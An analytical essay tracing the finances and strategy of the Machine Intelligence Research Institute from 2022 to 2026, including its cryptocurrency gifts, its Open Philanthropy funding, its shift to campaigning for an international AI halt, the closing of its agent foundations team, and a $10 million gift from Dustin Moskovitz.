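The audits show the same net assets as the tax returns but different revenue, because audited revenue also includes donated office space and changes in the value of investments MIRI hadn't sold. Audited revenue was about −$0.5 million in 2022, $3.0 million in 2023 and $2.1 million in 2024.

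### How little MIRI raised

Donors gave MIRI $1.6 million in 2022, $1.2 million in 2023 and $0.6 million in 2024. These donations covered 18 per cent of its spending over the three years.

Much of the money wasn't even for MIRI's own work. In 2023 it received $921,000 that donors had restricted, and it released $993,445 of restricted money in addition to that year's $2.5 million from the MKR gift. It had started the year with $489,315 set aside for AI Impacts, the separate research group it housed:

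$489,315 + $921,000 − $993,445 = $416,870

That is exactly what MIRI still held for AI Impacts at the end of the year, so the $921,000 was almost certainly all for that group. The same calculation works for 2024. MIRI therefore raised only about $280,000 for itself in 2023 and $286,000 in 2024, each less than half of what its disappointing 2019 fundraiser raised.

In 2024 MIRI's investments returned $1.42 million, about five times what it raised from donors for its own work.

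MIRI spent its cash and left its investments alone. Between the end of 2021 and the end of 2024, its cash fell from $17.2 million to $2.2 million, while its investments went from roughly $12 million to $12.6 million. It no longer depended on the price of Ether, but about 85 per cent of its reserves now depended on the stock market. Another fall like the one in 2022 would have cost it about $2.5 million, or nearly five months of spending.

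### Open Philanthropy after 2020

Open Philanthropy clearly didn't renew its general support for MIRI at anything close to the earlier average of $4.38 million a year. Its last large grant covered 2020 and 2021, so a renewal would have appeared in MIRI's 2022 donations. All of MIRI's donors together gave little more than a third of that average in 2022, and MIRI had less than $300,000 a year in unrestricted donations over the next two years.

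MIRI's accounts don't list its donors, so they don't rule out a small grant. The only money in them that seems to have come from Good Ventures is $5,400 left over from the 2018 programme to retrain programmers. MIRI released that money in 2024.

In December 2024, MIRI explained that it hadn't needed more money "in some time" because it had received major support in 2020 and 2021 and had scaled back its alignment research. This explains why it held no public fundraisers, but it doesn't establish whether MIRI asked Open Philanthropy for a renewal or, if so, what answer it got.

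Open Philanthropy's reasons for not making a grant are harder to establish. The committee that set its earlier grants considered how much more money each organisation could use, and MIRI began 2022 with more than four years of spending in reserve. Open Philanthropy could have declined to give for that reason alone, even if it still liked MIRI's work, so the lack of a grant is poor evidence of what it thought of the work.

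MIRI began its public campaign for a halt to AI development in 2023, so the campaign can't have caused Open Philanthropy to let its support lapse in 2022, though it may have affected later decisions. In late 2024 MIRI didn't know how many of the funders who had supported its research in 2019 would also support its new work. Open Philanthropy was by far the largest of them, so MIRI probably had no firm promise from it.

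### Growing pessimism in 2021 and 2022

MIRI gave up its private research push at the end of 2020 and spent the next two years looking for something better, according to its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024). It continued agent foundations and what remained of the abandoned programme on a smaller scale, and explored some other research ideas. It also held long discussions with other people working on AI risk, wrote up many of its background views, and helped set up a shared workspace for other organisations, including the AI safety group Redwood Research.

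Much of MIRI's writing in these years was about how bad it thought the situation was. It believed that researchers, including its own, understood far too little about how to align AI systems smarter than humans. It thought most of the field was either working on other questions or assuming away the hardest parts of the problem. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he considered "the present gameboard to look incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone.

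MIRI still preferred research to politics. Until about 2023, it had much more hope in a technical solution, despite slow progress, because an international agreement to stop AI development seemed very difficult to reach and enforce.

### The call for a halt

In March 2023 Yudkowsky published an article in *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, the computing jobs that produce the most powerful AI models. He wanted governments to enforce it through an international agreement. According to the *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024), the article was the most viewed page on *TIME*'s website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing.

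MIRI was surprised that many people with no background in the subject found the argument reasonable. Later that year, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists and public figures in signing a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In December Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, attended a US Senate forum. Senator Chuck Schumer opened it by asking everyone there how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

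MIRI had also become more worried about AI. According to its *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some MIRI staff had expected. They took this as evidence that companies might be able to build a catastrophically dangerous system with few or no new ideas, which would leave less time for alignment research.

MIRI changed its strategy because it thought policy work, though very unlikely to succeed, was more likely to succeed than any other plan it knew of. To take invented numbers, suppose MIRI had once thought that alignment research had a 2 per cent chance of preventing a disaster and that a treaty had a 0.5 per cent chance. If it later put research at 0.5 per cent and a treaty at 1 per cent, it should switch to the treaty, even though it had become less hopeful overall.

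### The new strategy and its critics

Bourgon announced the new strategy in January 2024. MIRI's main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood such systems far better. If governments weren't yet willing to halt it, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field if they later decided to. Public communication would support the policy work, and MIRI would continue some research at a lower priority.

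Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed in a footnote to the announcement. She accepted that MIRI could help with policy in the short term but thought research was its greater strength. She wanted more experimental work and more research that could support regulation, such as safety standards. She also expected that influencing the AI companies and building a consensus among scientists would achieve more than seeking major regulation within one to three years.

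A commenter on the announcement thought MIRI was giving up on alignment too soon, estimating that only about 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to the problem and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, because they held on to the idea of absolute rest. To an outsider, their field would have looked stuck until Einstein published special relativity in 1905. If alignment researchers have the wrong concepts, their slow progress is weak evidence of how hard the problem will be for someone with better ones.

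The analogy supports paying for more original research, but physicists had no deadline. In autumn 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers on when they expected artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system that can match people at most mental work. Their median answer was nine years. If that is right, an approach that might take decades to succeed isn't much use unless someone first delays such a system, which MIRI now wanted governments to do.

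MIRI hired staff for the new strategy. Gretta Duleba managed communications, and Stewart joined to write the newsletter, which had been on hold since July 2022. Thiergart and Peter Barnett started a technical governance team, which they hoped to expand to five to eight people by the end of 2024. Its job was to study how governments could monitor and restrict AI development in practice, and what was missing from AI companies' own safety policies. The team also answered government requests for comment, including some from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

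MIRI's tax-exempt status limited how much it could lobby, so it worked with organisations that had more freedom to do so.

### What the reserves paid for

MIRI's audited accounts divide its spending by purpose. The totals differ slightly from those on its tax returns.

| Year | Research ($ million) | Outreach ($ million) | Management and fundraising ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
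| 2022 | 3.58 | 0.19 | 1.59 | 5.36 |
| 2023 | 5.10 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 7.08 |
| 2024 | 3.25 | 1.76 | 1.47 | 6.48 |

Outreach grew from 4 per cent of spending in 2022 to 27 per cent in 2024. Some of this growth may have come from existing staff spending more time on outreach, since MIRI divides salaries according to how people use their time.

Research spending rose by more than 40 per cent in 2023, the year MIRI changed its strategy, so MIRI didn't pay for the first year of its campaign by cutting research. However, the table's research column covers more than alignment, and probably includes most of the $993,445 that MIRI spent on AI Impacts that year. MIRI also counts most of its governance work as research, so alignment research probably fell more in 2024 than the table suggests. A member of MIRI's communications team told Roko, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, that MIRI was doing "much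 less" alignment research than before.

Agent foundations was only part of this research. MIRI reported in January 2024 that the agent foundations team had stayed the same size and that MIRI hadn't tried to expand it, but didn't give a number. Garrabrant, Demski and a few others were members until the end. The team was probably a small fraction of the 20 or so research staff MIRI had employed at its peak.

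Garrabrant's best-known work from these years is finite factored sets, a mathematical framework for working out from statistics alone which of two things came first. Suppose someone has two lists of yes-or-no answers, A and B, and knows that one is a careless copy of the other. The lists disagree on 10 per cent of the answers where A has yes and 10 per cent of those where A has no. They disagree on 31 per cent of the answers where B has yes and 3 per cent of those where B has no. A is probably the original, because a careless copyist would make mistakes at the same rate whatever the original answer was.

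The correlation between A and B wouldn't reveal this by itself, since it is the same in both directions. To get useful evidence, the observer had to construct a third variable, whether the two lists disagree. Standard methods of causal inference usually start with a fixed set of variables, while Garrabrant's framework also considers variables that can be built from them. He presented it in May 2021, the same month as the two large cryptocurrency gifts, so earlier donors must have paid for most of the work. In late 2022 he followed it with a series of essays on geometric rationality, about when a reasoner should multiply values instead of adding them.

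An employee later defended this record in an online discussion of MIRI (2025), the institute's fundraising appeal. The employee thought the agent foundations team had been "a slam dunk at the time", because it produced a lot of good research and many of its ideas became basic to discussions of agency in AI. The employee also thought the private research push had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. MIRI closed the agent foundations team more than three years after the private research push failed.

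### The end of the agent foundations team

MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter*, published on 14 June, announced that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and that its members would continue as independent researchers. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic as AI advanced that this kind of work would produce significant results in time.

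MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, but decided against both. In fiscal sponsorship, a charity handles the money and legal paperwork of a project that raises its own funds, as MIRI already did for AI Impacts. MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" in the newsletter but didn't explain why a separation "made the most sense".

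Some readers found the decision odd. One asked why MIRI wouldn't sponsor alignment research if the purpose of a halt is to give researchers time to solve alignment. A MIRI staff member replied that MIRI still supported some alignment research and expected to support more, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep paying for it. The staff member personally thought it was good that the research existed.

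Demski (2024) was blunter, writing in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team as part of its change of strategy. He had lost much of his research time in the first half of the year to the discussions that led to this decision, and later to grant applications and job hunting. In August, more than a month after leaving, he still had no funding, so he invited readers to support him with monthly donations.

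He planned to continue much the same research, as several people inside and outside MIRI had advised. He mainly wanted to understand when an AI system that can rewrite itself will keep the properties that make it safe. Such a system has to decide whether to trust a successor that may be more intelligent and whose behaviour it can't predict in detail. Humans face a similar problem when they decide whether to trust an AI system.

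Demski also criticised MIRI's earlier secrecy. He accepted that some research should stay private, but doing private research had left him feeling somewhat burned out. He never understood exactly what was supposed to happen if MIRI's researchers found a good enough result, and he thought that a lack of outside feedback had slowed the research significantly. Soares, by contrast, had argued in 2018 that his colleagues thought more freely in private.

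MIRI probably gave its departing researchers some financial help, most likely severance pay. Garrabrant's pay and benefits rose from about $207,000 in 2023 to about $520,000 in 2024, although he left halfway through 2024. Demski's came to about $302,000. The tax return doesn't include a reason for these amounts.

A supporter who was helping the team find a new home had at first thought the separation was a serious mistake and had drafted an open letter against it. After talking to the researchers, the supporter decided that the team would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work, where they could raise money and set their own agendas. The researchers hadn't yet agreed on a leader or a common plan. The cryptocurrency gifts had made MIRI less dependent on its funders, but the agent foundations team still depended on MIRI's leaders, and MIRI's large reserves didn't protect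 the team's work once those leaders lost hope in it.

### The postponed fundraiser

In April 2024 MIRI said it might hold a fundraiser at the end of the year, its first since 2019. On 2 December it published an end-of-year update instead (MIRI, 2024). It had just over two years of reserves, which was its usual target and more than it had typically held during past fundraisers.

MIRI had expected to have less than two years of reserves by then. It said it still had more because it had spent less than planned and its investments in US and foreign stocks and bonds had done well. It projected spending of $5.6 million for 2024, year-end reserves of $16 million, and spending of $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025.

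These projections were too optimistic. MIRI spent $6.5 million in 2024, according to its tax return, though about $560,000 of that was for AI Impacts, which MIRI may have left out of its projection. It ended the year with net assets of $15.2 million. In its 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, but it spent $7.66 million, according to its audited accounts. Its reserves at the end of 2024 could therefore cover about two years of spending at the 2025 rate.

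MIRI still invited donations, partly to find out who would give. A reader complained that the update contained hardly any details of what MIRI had done that year and asked why donors should choose it over other organisations. A member of the communications team conceded the point. Much of the year had gone into hiring, training and preparing projects that MIRI hadn't yet announced. The staff member thought it reasonable for donors to wait until MIRI made a proper appeal the next year.

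Living on reserves let MIRI change its strategy, replace part of its staff and start writing a book without having to ask whether donors would pay for any of it. MIRI was free to do what it thought best, but the hidden drawback was that it was spending several million dollars a year on a plan donors hadn't yet had to judge.

### Did money drive the change of strategy?

A lack of money does little to explain the decline of MIRI's research. MIRI gave up its private research programme in December 2020, with another year of Open Philanthropy's largest grant to come. In 2022 it spent less than in any other year from 2019 to 2024, although it had begun the year with $29.6 million. If money had been the main constraint, MIRI would probably have spent more after the gifts of 2021.

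The same is true of agent foundations. MIRI had about $17 million when the team left in mid-2024. Suppose it would have cost $1 million a year to keep the team, enough for four researchers at what MIRI paid Garrabrant in 2023, plus some overheads. By MIRI's own projections, this would have shortened its runway at the end of the year:

- without the team, $16 million ÷ $6.5–7 million a year ≈ 27 to 30 months
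- with the team, $16 million ÷ $7.5–8 million a year ≈ 24 to 26 months

MIRI could have kept the team and still had roughly the two years of reserves it wanted, although further hiring after 2025 might have taken it slightly below that. It also turned down fiscal sponsorship, which would have let the researchers raise their own money. This suggests that cost was not its main objection to keeping the team.

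The employee who defended MIRI's record also said that MIRI usually decides whether something is worth doing and then looks for the money, in its reserves or from supporters, rather than dividing a fixed sum between competing projects. This fits its decisions from 2021 to 2024, when it cut research it had lost faith in while it still had money to spare.

But MIRI had two or three years of reserves and had to think about who would pay for its work after that. Agent foundations had always been hard to fund, and a public campaign might appeal to more people. MIRI thought it might be easier to raise money for the new strategy because the argument for it was simpler and less technical and AI risk was getting more attention. Its leaders could have preferred the campaign partly for this reason, even if MIRI was never short of cash.

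MIRI's behaviour gives this theory little support. It thought fundraising might just as easily become harder, in which case it would have to scale back its plans drastically. It was giving up the kind of work its largest institutional funder had paid for, and no major funder had yet agreed to support the new work. If it had chosen the new strategy to attract donations, it would have had good reason to start asking for them soon, but it spent only $22,430 on fundraising in 2024 and put off its appeal for a year.

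MIRI's stated reason, that time was running out, is more convincing because MIRI had been saying so since 2020 and had acted on it before it needed new donors. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisers thought agent foundations research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. By 2023, most of MIRI's researchers expected artificial general intelligence in less than ten years. MIRI's leaders came to share one of Open Philanthropy's main doubts about the research only after they no longer needed its money.

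## 2025 and 2026: fundraising again, and a gift from Dustin Moskovitz

In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. The last part of the 2021 MKR gift had become available that year. MIRI expected to have $10 million at the end of the year if it raised no more money, and to spend about $8 million in 2026. Two years of reserves would therefore take $16 million:

(2 × $8 million) − $10 million = $6 million

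MIRI made this $6 million its target. SFF's matching offer could supply $1.6 million, which left $4.4 million for other donors. Reaching a stretch target of $10 million would let MIRI hire faster and try more projects without falling below two years of reserves.

The $8 million budget was the middle of a wide range. It included $0.6 million to $1 million for new staff, and MIRI thought spending could exceed $10 million if it grew quickly. MIRI had about seven full-time communications staff, counting Soares and Yudkowsky, and said it didn't know whether it would hire one or two more or many more, partly because of funding. After several years of ample reserves, its plans again depended partly on donations.

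### The 2025 accounts

MIRI's biggest project of 2025 was a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. The book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction bestseller list. The table compares MIRI's audited spending with the year before.

| Purpose | 2024 ($ million) | 2025 ($ million) |
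|---|---|---|
| Research | 3.25 | 1.76 |
| Outreach | 1.76 | 3.80 |
| Management and fundraising | 1.47 | 2.09 |
| Total | 6.48 | 7.66 |

Outreach rose from 27 per cent of spending to half. According to MIRI's audited accounts, advertising alone rose from $250 to $350,309, and payments to contractors roughly doubled to $1.46 million. Research spending fell by 46 per cent. Part of that fall must be due to the agent foundations team leaving in mid-2024.

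MIRI received $377,593 from book sales and royalties in 2025, only slightly more than it spent on advertising. It told donors in its appeal that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than the book brought in.

MIRI's total revenue was $4.58 million, including $1.79 million from investments and $2.29 million from donations and grants. It spent $3.07 million more than it took in, using up a fifth of its net assets. Its unrestricted net assets still rose from $9.0 million to $12.2 million, because the last of the MKR money moved from restricted to unrestricted funds.

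At the end of 2025 MIRI had $11.95 million in cash, investments and other financial assets that it could use freely. Without the $1.80 million that donors gave in the fundraiser, it would have had about $10.15 million, close to its forecast of $10 million even though it had overspent.

Donors had restricted only $195,310 of what MIRI held at the end of the year. Of this, $192,911 was for the Eisenstat Research Program, presumably named after Sam Eisenstat, a researcher who joined MIRI in 2017. If he was continuing his earlier mathematical work, outside donors were paying for a small amount of the kind of research that MIRI's leaders had stopped funding in 2024.

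### How the fundraiser went

Donors gave $1,802,437 and SFF added its full $1.6 million, for a total of $3.4 million, or 57 per cent of the target. MIRI had received only $514,853 from donors by the end of 24 December, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Donors gave the other $1,287,584 over the last week, including $582,427 on 31 December.

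The gifts of the last week also secured about $1.09 million from SFF. Together, those gifts and SFF's money came to $2.37 million, 70 per cent of the fundraiser's total. The margin was narrow, because MIRI's first count in January came to just over $1.6 million. Late payments, including posted cheques and employers' matching gifts, later raised the count to $1.8 million.

MIRI called this its largest fundraiser ever, ahead of the $2.5 million it raised in December 2017. The record depends on SFF's match. Excluding matching money, donors gave about $2.2 million in 2017 and $1.8 million in 2025, and US consumer prices rose by about 30 per cent between those years.

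About 350 people gave, nearly the same number as in 2017, although MIRI counted all anonymous donors as one. Of these, 155 had given before and provided 62 per cent of the money, an average of about $7,200 each. The other 195 were new and gave an average of about $3,500. Because more than half of the donors were new, the book and the public campaign seem to have been reaching people who hadn't supported MIRI's research. But MIRI had lost many of its old donors during six years without an appeal, so the new ones did little more than replace them.

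MIRI said it may have missed the target partly because cryptocurrency prices were down for much of the last quarter of 2025. It had received substantial support from cryptocurrency holders in boom years. Its accounts are consistent with this explanation. All the coins donated to MIRI in 2025 were worth only about 7 per cent of the fundraiser's $1.8 million, compared with 66 per cent of the money in 2017. Some holders may also have given ordinary money, which the accounts wouldn't show separately.

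Prices can't be the whole explanation, because ether ended 2025 at roughly $3,000, about four times its price at the end of 2017. Anyone who had held it since then could still afford to give generously. A recent fall might have made holders want to wait, as some told MIRI they were doing after the crash of 2018. They might also have lost touch with MIRI, or been more interested in its mathematical research than in its political work.

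MIRI was also selective about whom it asked. In an online discussion of MIRI's fundraising appeal, an employee said that some donors are happy to pay for a variety of unusual experiments, most of which will probably fail, while others want to buy a specific, known product. The employee thought the second group should send MIRI less of their money. MIRI wanted to be able to try odd things without justifying each one exhaustively.

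A critic in the same discussion replied that other charities with equally flexible plans still tell donors which projects succeeded, which failed and what they cost. The complaint is reasonable, because donors who can't compare MIRI with the alternatives have to rely on trust. MIRI's approach leaves it free to change course, but also limits its donors to people who already trust its judgment, few of whom can give millions.

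### The gifts of early 2026

In January 2026 a donor contacted MIRI and offered $2.9 million to complete its fundraising goal. MIRI had first calculated that it was about $2.8 million short. Shortly after the offer, Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. The table includes both gifts and the December fundraiser.

| Source | Amount ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | 10.0 | 61% |
| Anonymous donor | 2.9 | 18% |
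| About 350 fundraiser donors | 1.8 | 11% |
| SFF match | 1.6 | 10% |
| Total | 16.3 | 100% |

MIRI wrote that the new money had roughly tripled its reserves. Adding $16.3 million to the $10 million it had expected to hold gives $26.3 million, or 2.6 times as much. The increase is closer to threefold if MIRI was comparing its spring 2026 reserves with what it would have had left by then without the gifts.

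The anonymous donor was almost certainly an Ethereum investor. By August 2026, MIRI's transparency page listed "A different anonymous Ethereum cryptocurrency investor in 2026" among donors of at least $500,000. The list is ordered roughly by amount, and this investor is between Buterin, who has given $5.4 million, and Tallinn, who has given $1.6 million. A gift of $2.9 million fits there, and MIRI has announced no other large anonymous gift in 2026.

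"Different" means this wasn't the investor who gave the MKR in 2021. MIRI had found another large donor from the Ethereum world, even though cryptocurrency prices were well below their level of the previous autumn. MIRI didn't announce whether the investor gave Ether or dollars.

### Where Moskovitz's $10 million came from

MIRI named Moskovitz as the donor and didn't mention Good Ventures or Open Philanthropy, which had become Coefficient Giving two months earlier. This wording suggests a personal gift, but people often credit wealthy donors with money their foundations gave.

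Moskovitz and Tuna could give from several sources. Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion in late 2025 and the assets of his foundation, Good Ventures, at about $10 billion. The couple also had money in donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a public charity that legally owns the money and usually follows the donor's advice on where to send it. A gift made on Moskovitz's advice can therefore come from such a fund without appearing in Good Ventures' records.

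MIRI's lifetime donation totals are a little more evidence that the $10 million was not given on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. On 30 April 2026 MIRI credited Open Philanthropy with $15.93 million, about $1.17 million more than in 2021. That increase, which may be money for AI Impacts, is far too small to include the $10 million. MIRI would probably have included the gift if Good Ventures had paid it on Open Philanthropy's recommendation.

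But Moskovitz had no entry of his own either, so MIRI may not have added the gift yet. He was also missing from the transparency page in August, although $10 million would have put him third on it. A personal gift, or one from a donor-advised fund, is somewhat more likely than an ordinary Open Philanthropy grant, but the evidence is weak.

MIRI's independence from Open Philanthropy has also become harder to check. Open Philanthropy used to publish a list of its grants, but under its new name it features only selected ones, according to a comment in *Eric Dalva's quick takes*, a discussion thread. The lack of a public grant page for MIRI in 2026 is therefore only weak evidence that MIRI received no grant.

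Neither Moskovitz nor MIRI seems to have published his reasons. The thread Dalva started also quotes Moskovitz as confirming that "surging budgets in 2026 across all categories" were planned, so the gift may have been part of a general increase. At $10 million, it was small by his standards. He and Tuna gave away more than $600 million in the 2025 financial year, according to Forbes India, and the gift was less than 0.05% of his fortune and the foundation's assets combined.

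Moskovitz's public statements later in the year make the gift less surprising. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces part of a *New York Times* article about Anthropic, an AI company that was about to sell shares to the public. Moskovitz, one of Anthropic's first investors, told the newspaper that AI was "moving too fast" and that the company and its competitors should slow down and stop racing.

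This is milder than MIRI's position, since slowing down is far short of an international halt. He also made the statement ten months after the gift and didn't mention MIRI in the published extract. He might have given because he agreed with the campaign, because he liked the book, or because he thought someone should be making the argument even if it was overstated.

### A gift from the man and a grant from his staff

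From 2016 to 2020, MIRI had to satisfy Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers to receive the couple's money. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) names the committee that investigated that year's grant. Committee members and MIRI staff reviewed the page before publication. Anyone could read there how much MIRI would get, for how long, and who had made the decision.

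Moskovitz doesn't have to go through this process when he gives his own money. If he decided alone, MIRI had to persuade only one person, who had followed AI risk for a decade, and no committee averaged his view with those of people who had more doubts. This resembles how McCaleb and Buterin gave, and it suits an organisation that dislikes justifying its projects one at a time.

It also leaves MIRI with less guidance on how to secure further funding. In 2016 Open Philanthropy told MIRI what might persuade it to renew its grant. MIRI has published no term, conditions or prospect of renewal for the $10 million. If Moskovitz loses interest, there may be no programme officer familiar with MIRI to argue for another gift.

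Other donors also learn less from the 2026 gift. In 2016, they could read Open Philanthropy's reasons and disagree with them. Now they know only that Moskovitz, a well-informed billionaire, thought MIRI was worth $10 million. They can't infer that Open Philanthropy's staff have changed their minds about MIRI, because nobody has disclosed whether he asked them.

### MIRI and the Moskovitz fortune

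Before 2026, MIRI could fairly claim that it no longer depended on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which funds Open Philanthropy. After the $10 million gift, the couple's money was again the largest part of MIRI's new income. MIRI could then claim only that its funding did not depend on what Open Philanthropy's staff thought of it.

Open Philanthropy and Moskovitz have now given almost the same amount in total as Buterin and the anonymous Ethereum investors. Open Philanthropy's $15.9 million and Moskovitz's $10 million add up to $25.9 million. Buterin and the anonymous investors had given about $23 million by May 2021, and the gift of $2.9 million brings their total to about $25.9 million.

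But a charity can get most of its new money from one donor without depending on that donor. The table starts with the $11.95 million that MIRI could use freely at the end of 2025 and adds the gifts one at a time. It lists SFF's $1.6 million separately because MIRI's 2025 accounts can't have included it. Together with the $1.8 million from fundraiser donors, it would exceed the $2.29 million that MIRI received in all donations and grants that year.

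| Money available for 2026 | Amount ($ million) | Runway at $8 million a year | Runway at $10 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves and SFF match | 13.6 | 20 months | 16 months |
| With the anonymous gift | 16.5 | 25 months | 20 months |
| With Moskovitz's gift as well | 26.5 | 40 months | 32 months |

MIRI had already reached its goal of two years of reserves before counting Moskovitz's gift, because an Ethereum investor had closed the gap. Moskovitz's money added 15 months at the planned rate of spending, so it gave MIRI room to grow rather than rescuing it. He can't take the gift back, so in the short run it made MIRI freer to do things its funders, including him, might dislike.

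Moskovitz's gift would give MIRI little extra protection if MIRI used it to grow. If MIRI could repeat the 2025 fundraiser every year, match included, it would raise $3.4 million a year. Spending $8 million a year would then take $4.6 million a year from its reserves, which would last about three and a half years without the gift and almost six with it. If MIRI grew to spend $10 million a year, the annual gap would be $6.6 million, and the reserves would last only four years even with the gift. Few donors other than Moskovitz could fill a gap of that size.

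His wealth is also tied to the industry MIRI wants to halt. He and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. Forbes India estimated the shares at $500 million that November, and a year later they were worth billions, according to the article Jacobine reproduced. The couple's spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. If governments adopted MIRI's proposed halt, the shares would presumably lose much of their value, and the couple would have less to give away. That gives them a reason to oppose the halt, but Moskovitz still gave $10 million to the campaign for it.

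### MIRI's finances at the end of 2026

MIRI doesn't expect to publish its audited accounts for 2026 until late 2027, so any figure for its funds at the end of 2026 is an estimate. If it started the year with $26.5 million and spent between $8 million and $10 million, it would have between $16.5 million and $18.5 million left, before counting new donations and investment gains or losses. That would last 20 to 28 months at the same rates of spending.

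Investment gains or losses could change this noticeably. At the end of 2025, about three quarters of MIRI's financial assets were in shares. MIRI hasn't published how it invested the $10 million, but if about three quarters of $26.5 million were in shares, a 20% fall in the stock market would cost it about $4 million, or six months of spending at the planned rate.

MIRI said the gifts would let it be much more confident about hiring. In December it had told donors that it needed someone to track developments in AI and how people were responding to them. In 2026 it launched AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis by its writers and analysts, which fits that plan. MIRI doesn't seem to have published how many people it hired.

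In autumn 2026, the recent posts on MIRI's updates page included policy memos and an offer of 1,000 free e-book copies of the book, but no new fundraiser. MIRI needed a fundraiser less than it had a year earlier. Before the gifts, it had expected to spend much of 2026 raising money.

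## How much independence the cryptocurrency gifts bought

MIRI received $19.97 million from the two cryptocurrency gifts of 2021 and $14.6 million from Open Philanthropy's four general-support grants. A rough way to compare their importance is to remove each from MIRI's accounts in turn, keeping everything else the same, including MIRI's spending.

The table starts from the net assets on MIRI's tax returns, as compiled by ProPublica. The figures for 2022 to 2024 match MIRI's audited accounts to the dollar. The last column removes each of Open Philanthropy's payments in the year MIRI most likely received it. A negative figure means MIRI would have run out of money without them.

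| End of year | Actual net assets ($ million) | Without the 2021 gifts ($ million) | Without Open Philanthropy's grants ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8.91 | 8.91 | 5.91 |
| 2019 | 8.62 | 8.62 | 2.78 |
| 2020 | 9.56 | 9.56 | −0.66 |
| 2021 | 29.61 | 9.64 | 15.01 |
| 2022 | 23.76 | 3.79 | 9.15 |
| 2023 | 19.66 | −0.31 | 5.05 |
| 2024 | 15.24 | −4.73 | 0.64 |

### Without the 2021 gifts

Without the gifts, MIRI would have had $3.79 million at the end of 2022. About $0.49 million of that was for AI Impacts, the research group it housed, which left $3.29 million for MIRI itself. It used up about $4.03 million of its own money in 2023, so the rest would have lasted:

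($3.29 million ÷ $4.03 million) × 12 ≈ 10 months

MIRI would have run out around October 2023, about three months before it announced its new strategy.

The exact date is uncertain because it depends on the stock market. MIRI lost $2.14 million on its investments in 2022 and made about $1.5 million in 2023. Without the gifts, it would have had less to invest, and if it had held no investments in those two years, it would have ended 2023 with about $0.3 million, which is still less than it was holding for AI Impacts.

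The earlier gifts added less time. If MIRI had also gone without the $3.8 million in cryptocurrency it received in 2017 and 2018, its money would have run out at the end of 2022 instead.

### Without Open Philanthropy's grants

Without Open Philanthropy's grants, MIRI would have run out of money during 2020 at its actual rate of spending. By May 2021, when the two large gifts arrived, it would have been roughly $2.8 million short. The cryptocurrency gifts were large enough to make up for the missing grants through the end of 2024, with $0.64 million left over, but they came too late for MIRI to rely on them alone.

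The investor who gave the MKR let MIRI spend only $2.5 million of it a year until 2025. Even if someone had lent MIRI enough to survive until May, without Open Philanthropy's grants it would have run out of usable money around the middle of 2022, with about $11 million of the MKR money that it could not yet spend. At the end of 2022 MIRI had $12.18 million in unrestricted net assets, less than the $14.6 million that Open Philanthropy had given. MIRI could have asked the investor to lift the cap, but the investor had no obligation to agree.

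MIRI would not have been free to spend the remaining $0.64 million at the end of 2024. Donors had restricted $6.25 million of what it held then, so its unrestricted funds would have had a deficit of $5.6 million.

### What the calculations leave out

MIRI would have noticed that it was running out of money and spent less. Without the 2021 gifts, it would have started 2022 with $9.64 million, and donors gave it another $3.4 million over the next three years. Ignoring investment returns, it could have spent:

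($9.64 million + $3.4 million) ÷ 3 ≈ $4.3 million a year

That is 30 per cent less than the $6.2 million a year it spent, and it would have left nothing at the end of 2024. Salaries, benefits and payroll taxes made up about 73 per cent of MIRI's spending over those years, so it could not have saved this much without cutting staff costs, even if it had cancelled everything else, including the rent. To finish 2024 with the two years of reserves it wanted, MIRI would have had to spend only $2.6 million a year, well below what it spent in 2018.

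Other donors might also have helped if MIRI had kept holding fundraisers. Its 2018 and 2019 fundraisers raised $0.95 million and $0.60 million. Similar amounts each year from 2021 to 2023 would have kept it going until the spring or summer of 2024.

Open Philanthropy could have made a much bigger difference. Its grants averaged $4.38 million a year in 2020 and 2021. If it had kept giving half that, about $2.2 million a year, MIRI would have had $1.8 million left at the end of 2024 without cutting anything. Open Philanthropy might well have been more willing to renew its support if MIRI had not just received $20 million. If so, the gifts replaced some money that MIRI would have had anyway. For example, if they cost MIRI $6.6 million in grants over three years, they left it only $13.4 million better off.

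But MIRI would have had to ask for that money. Open Philanthropy's last two grants each covered two years, so on the same schedule it would have decided on new ones around the beginning of 2022, when MIRI had no main project, and the beginning of 2024, when MIRI was announcing that it would put politics ahead of research. Open Philanthropy might have agreed both times, but MIRI didn't need to ask. This is the strongest argument that the gifts made MIRI more independent, and it holds whether or not MIRI would otherwise have gone bankrupt.

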